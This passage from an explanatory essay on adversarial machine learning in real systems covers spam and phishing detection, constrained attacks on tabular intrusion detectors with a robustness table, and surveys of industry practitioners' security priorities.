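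Real systems also have more parts than a toolkit's wrapper covers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam detector. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The detector doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered the response, and HopSkipJump can't work under these conditions.

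Query counts also leave out the attacker's time, and a criminal might well prefer a faster method that uses more queries. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven models without changing how the pages looked. Ties went to the team that used fewer queries. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages instead of an attack algorithm.

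Research papers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Some newer work does model less sophisticated attackers. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who doesn't compute gradients but tries random changes and keeps the best.

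### Realistic inputs in tables of data

Attackers also rarely have access to the gradients of network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders usually can't query these detectors either. A detector typically receives a table with one row per connection and columns for properties such as the protocol and the number of bytes sent. As in the CARE experiments, an altered row has to describe a connection that could exist.

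*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by attacking CatBoost, a decision-tree model, using 1,000 connections and four features. Two of the features were categories, each stored as a row of zeros with a single 1. The constrained attacks rounded whole-number features and restored exactly one 1 per category after the attack had finished.

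| Untargeted attack | Predictions changed, unconstrained | Predictions changed, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | – | 89.2% |

The unconstrained HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can contain only 0 or 1. No network could produce such a connection, so the attack's 81.8 per cent success rate is weak evidence about security. But the constrained version's 42.9 per cent underestimates the danger, because A2PM changed 89.2 per cent of predictions with valid inputs. A2PM took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump. Testing a tabular model with image attacks can therefore exaggerate an attack's success and still miss the model's real weakness.

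Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, combines three measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100 and gives unrealistic examples less weight in two of them. In the worst case, the model scored 13 against the constrained attacks and A2PM, but 73 against the unconstrained ones. The 73 is high because AURORA gives the unconstrained attacks' invalid examples almost no weight, so it doesn't show that those attacks are weaker. Without that adjustment, the same formula gives about 12.

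The fall from 73 to 13 isn't due to the constraints alone, because only the second set of attacks included A2PM. Without A2PM, the worst-case score would be about 56. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and its constraints don't check how features depend on each other or whether the altered connection could still carry out an attack. Still, it shows that anyone using ART's query attacks on tabular data should check the altered rows before trusting the success rate.

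### What practitioners say

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Twenty-five said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Most built models with general frameworks such as PyTorch, for which attack toolkits already existed, so the problem was partly a lack of awareness and skill. Ten used machine learning as a service from companies such as Microsoft or Amazon. Customers of these services could usually run only a toolkit's query and transfer attacks.

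Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out start-ups and had an unusually large share of security-sensitive organisations. Those organisations were probably better prepared than most, so industry as a whole may have been less prepared in 2020 than the sample.

Later surveys were larger, with Grosse and colleagues questioning 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and 271 for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). The second survey found that research often assumes attackers have more access than real systems give them. Apruzzese and colleagues report that when practitioners in Grosse's work were asked whether they secure their models, a typical reply was "Why do so?" *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which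 72 participants showed little awareness of adversarial threats because they put functionality first in their work.

People interested in security are probably more likely to answer these surveys. Respondents may also not know about attacks on their own systems, or may not be allowed to discuss them. The answers are therefore better evidence of practitioners' priorities than of how often attacks happen. A company whose attackers succeed by blurring a logo can reasonably give adversarial examples a low priority, but this also means that few people are looking for more sophisticated attacks.
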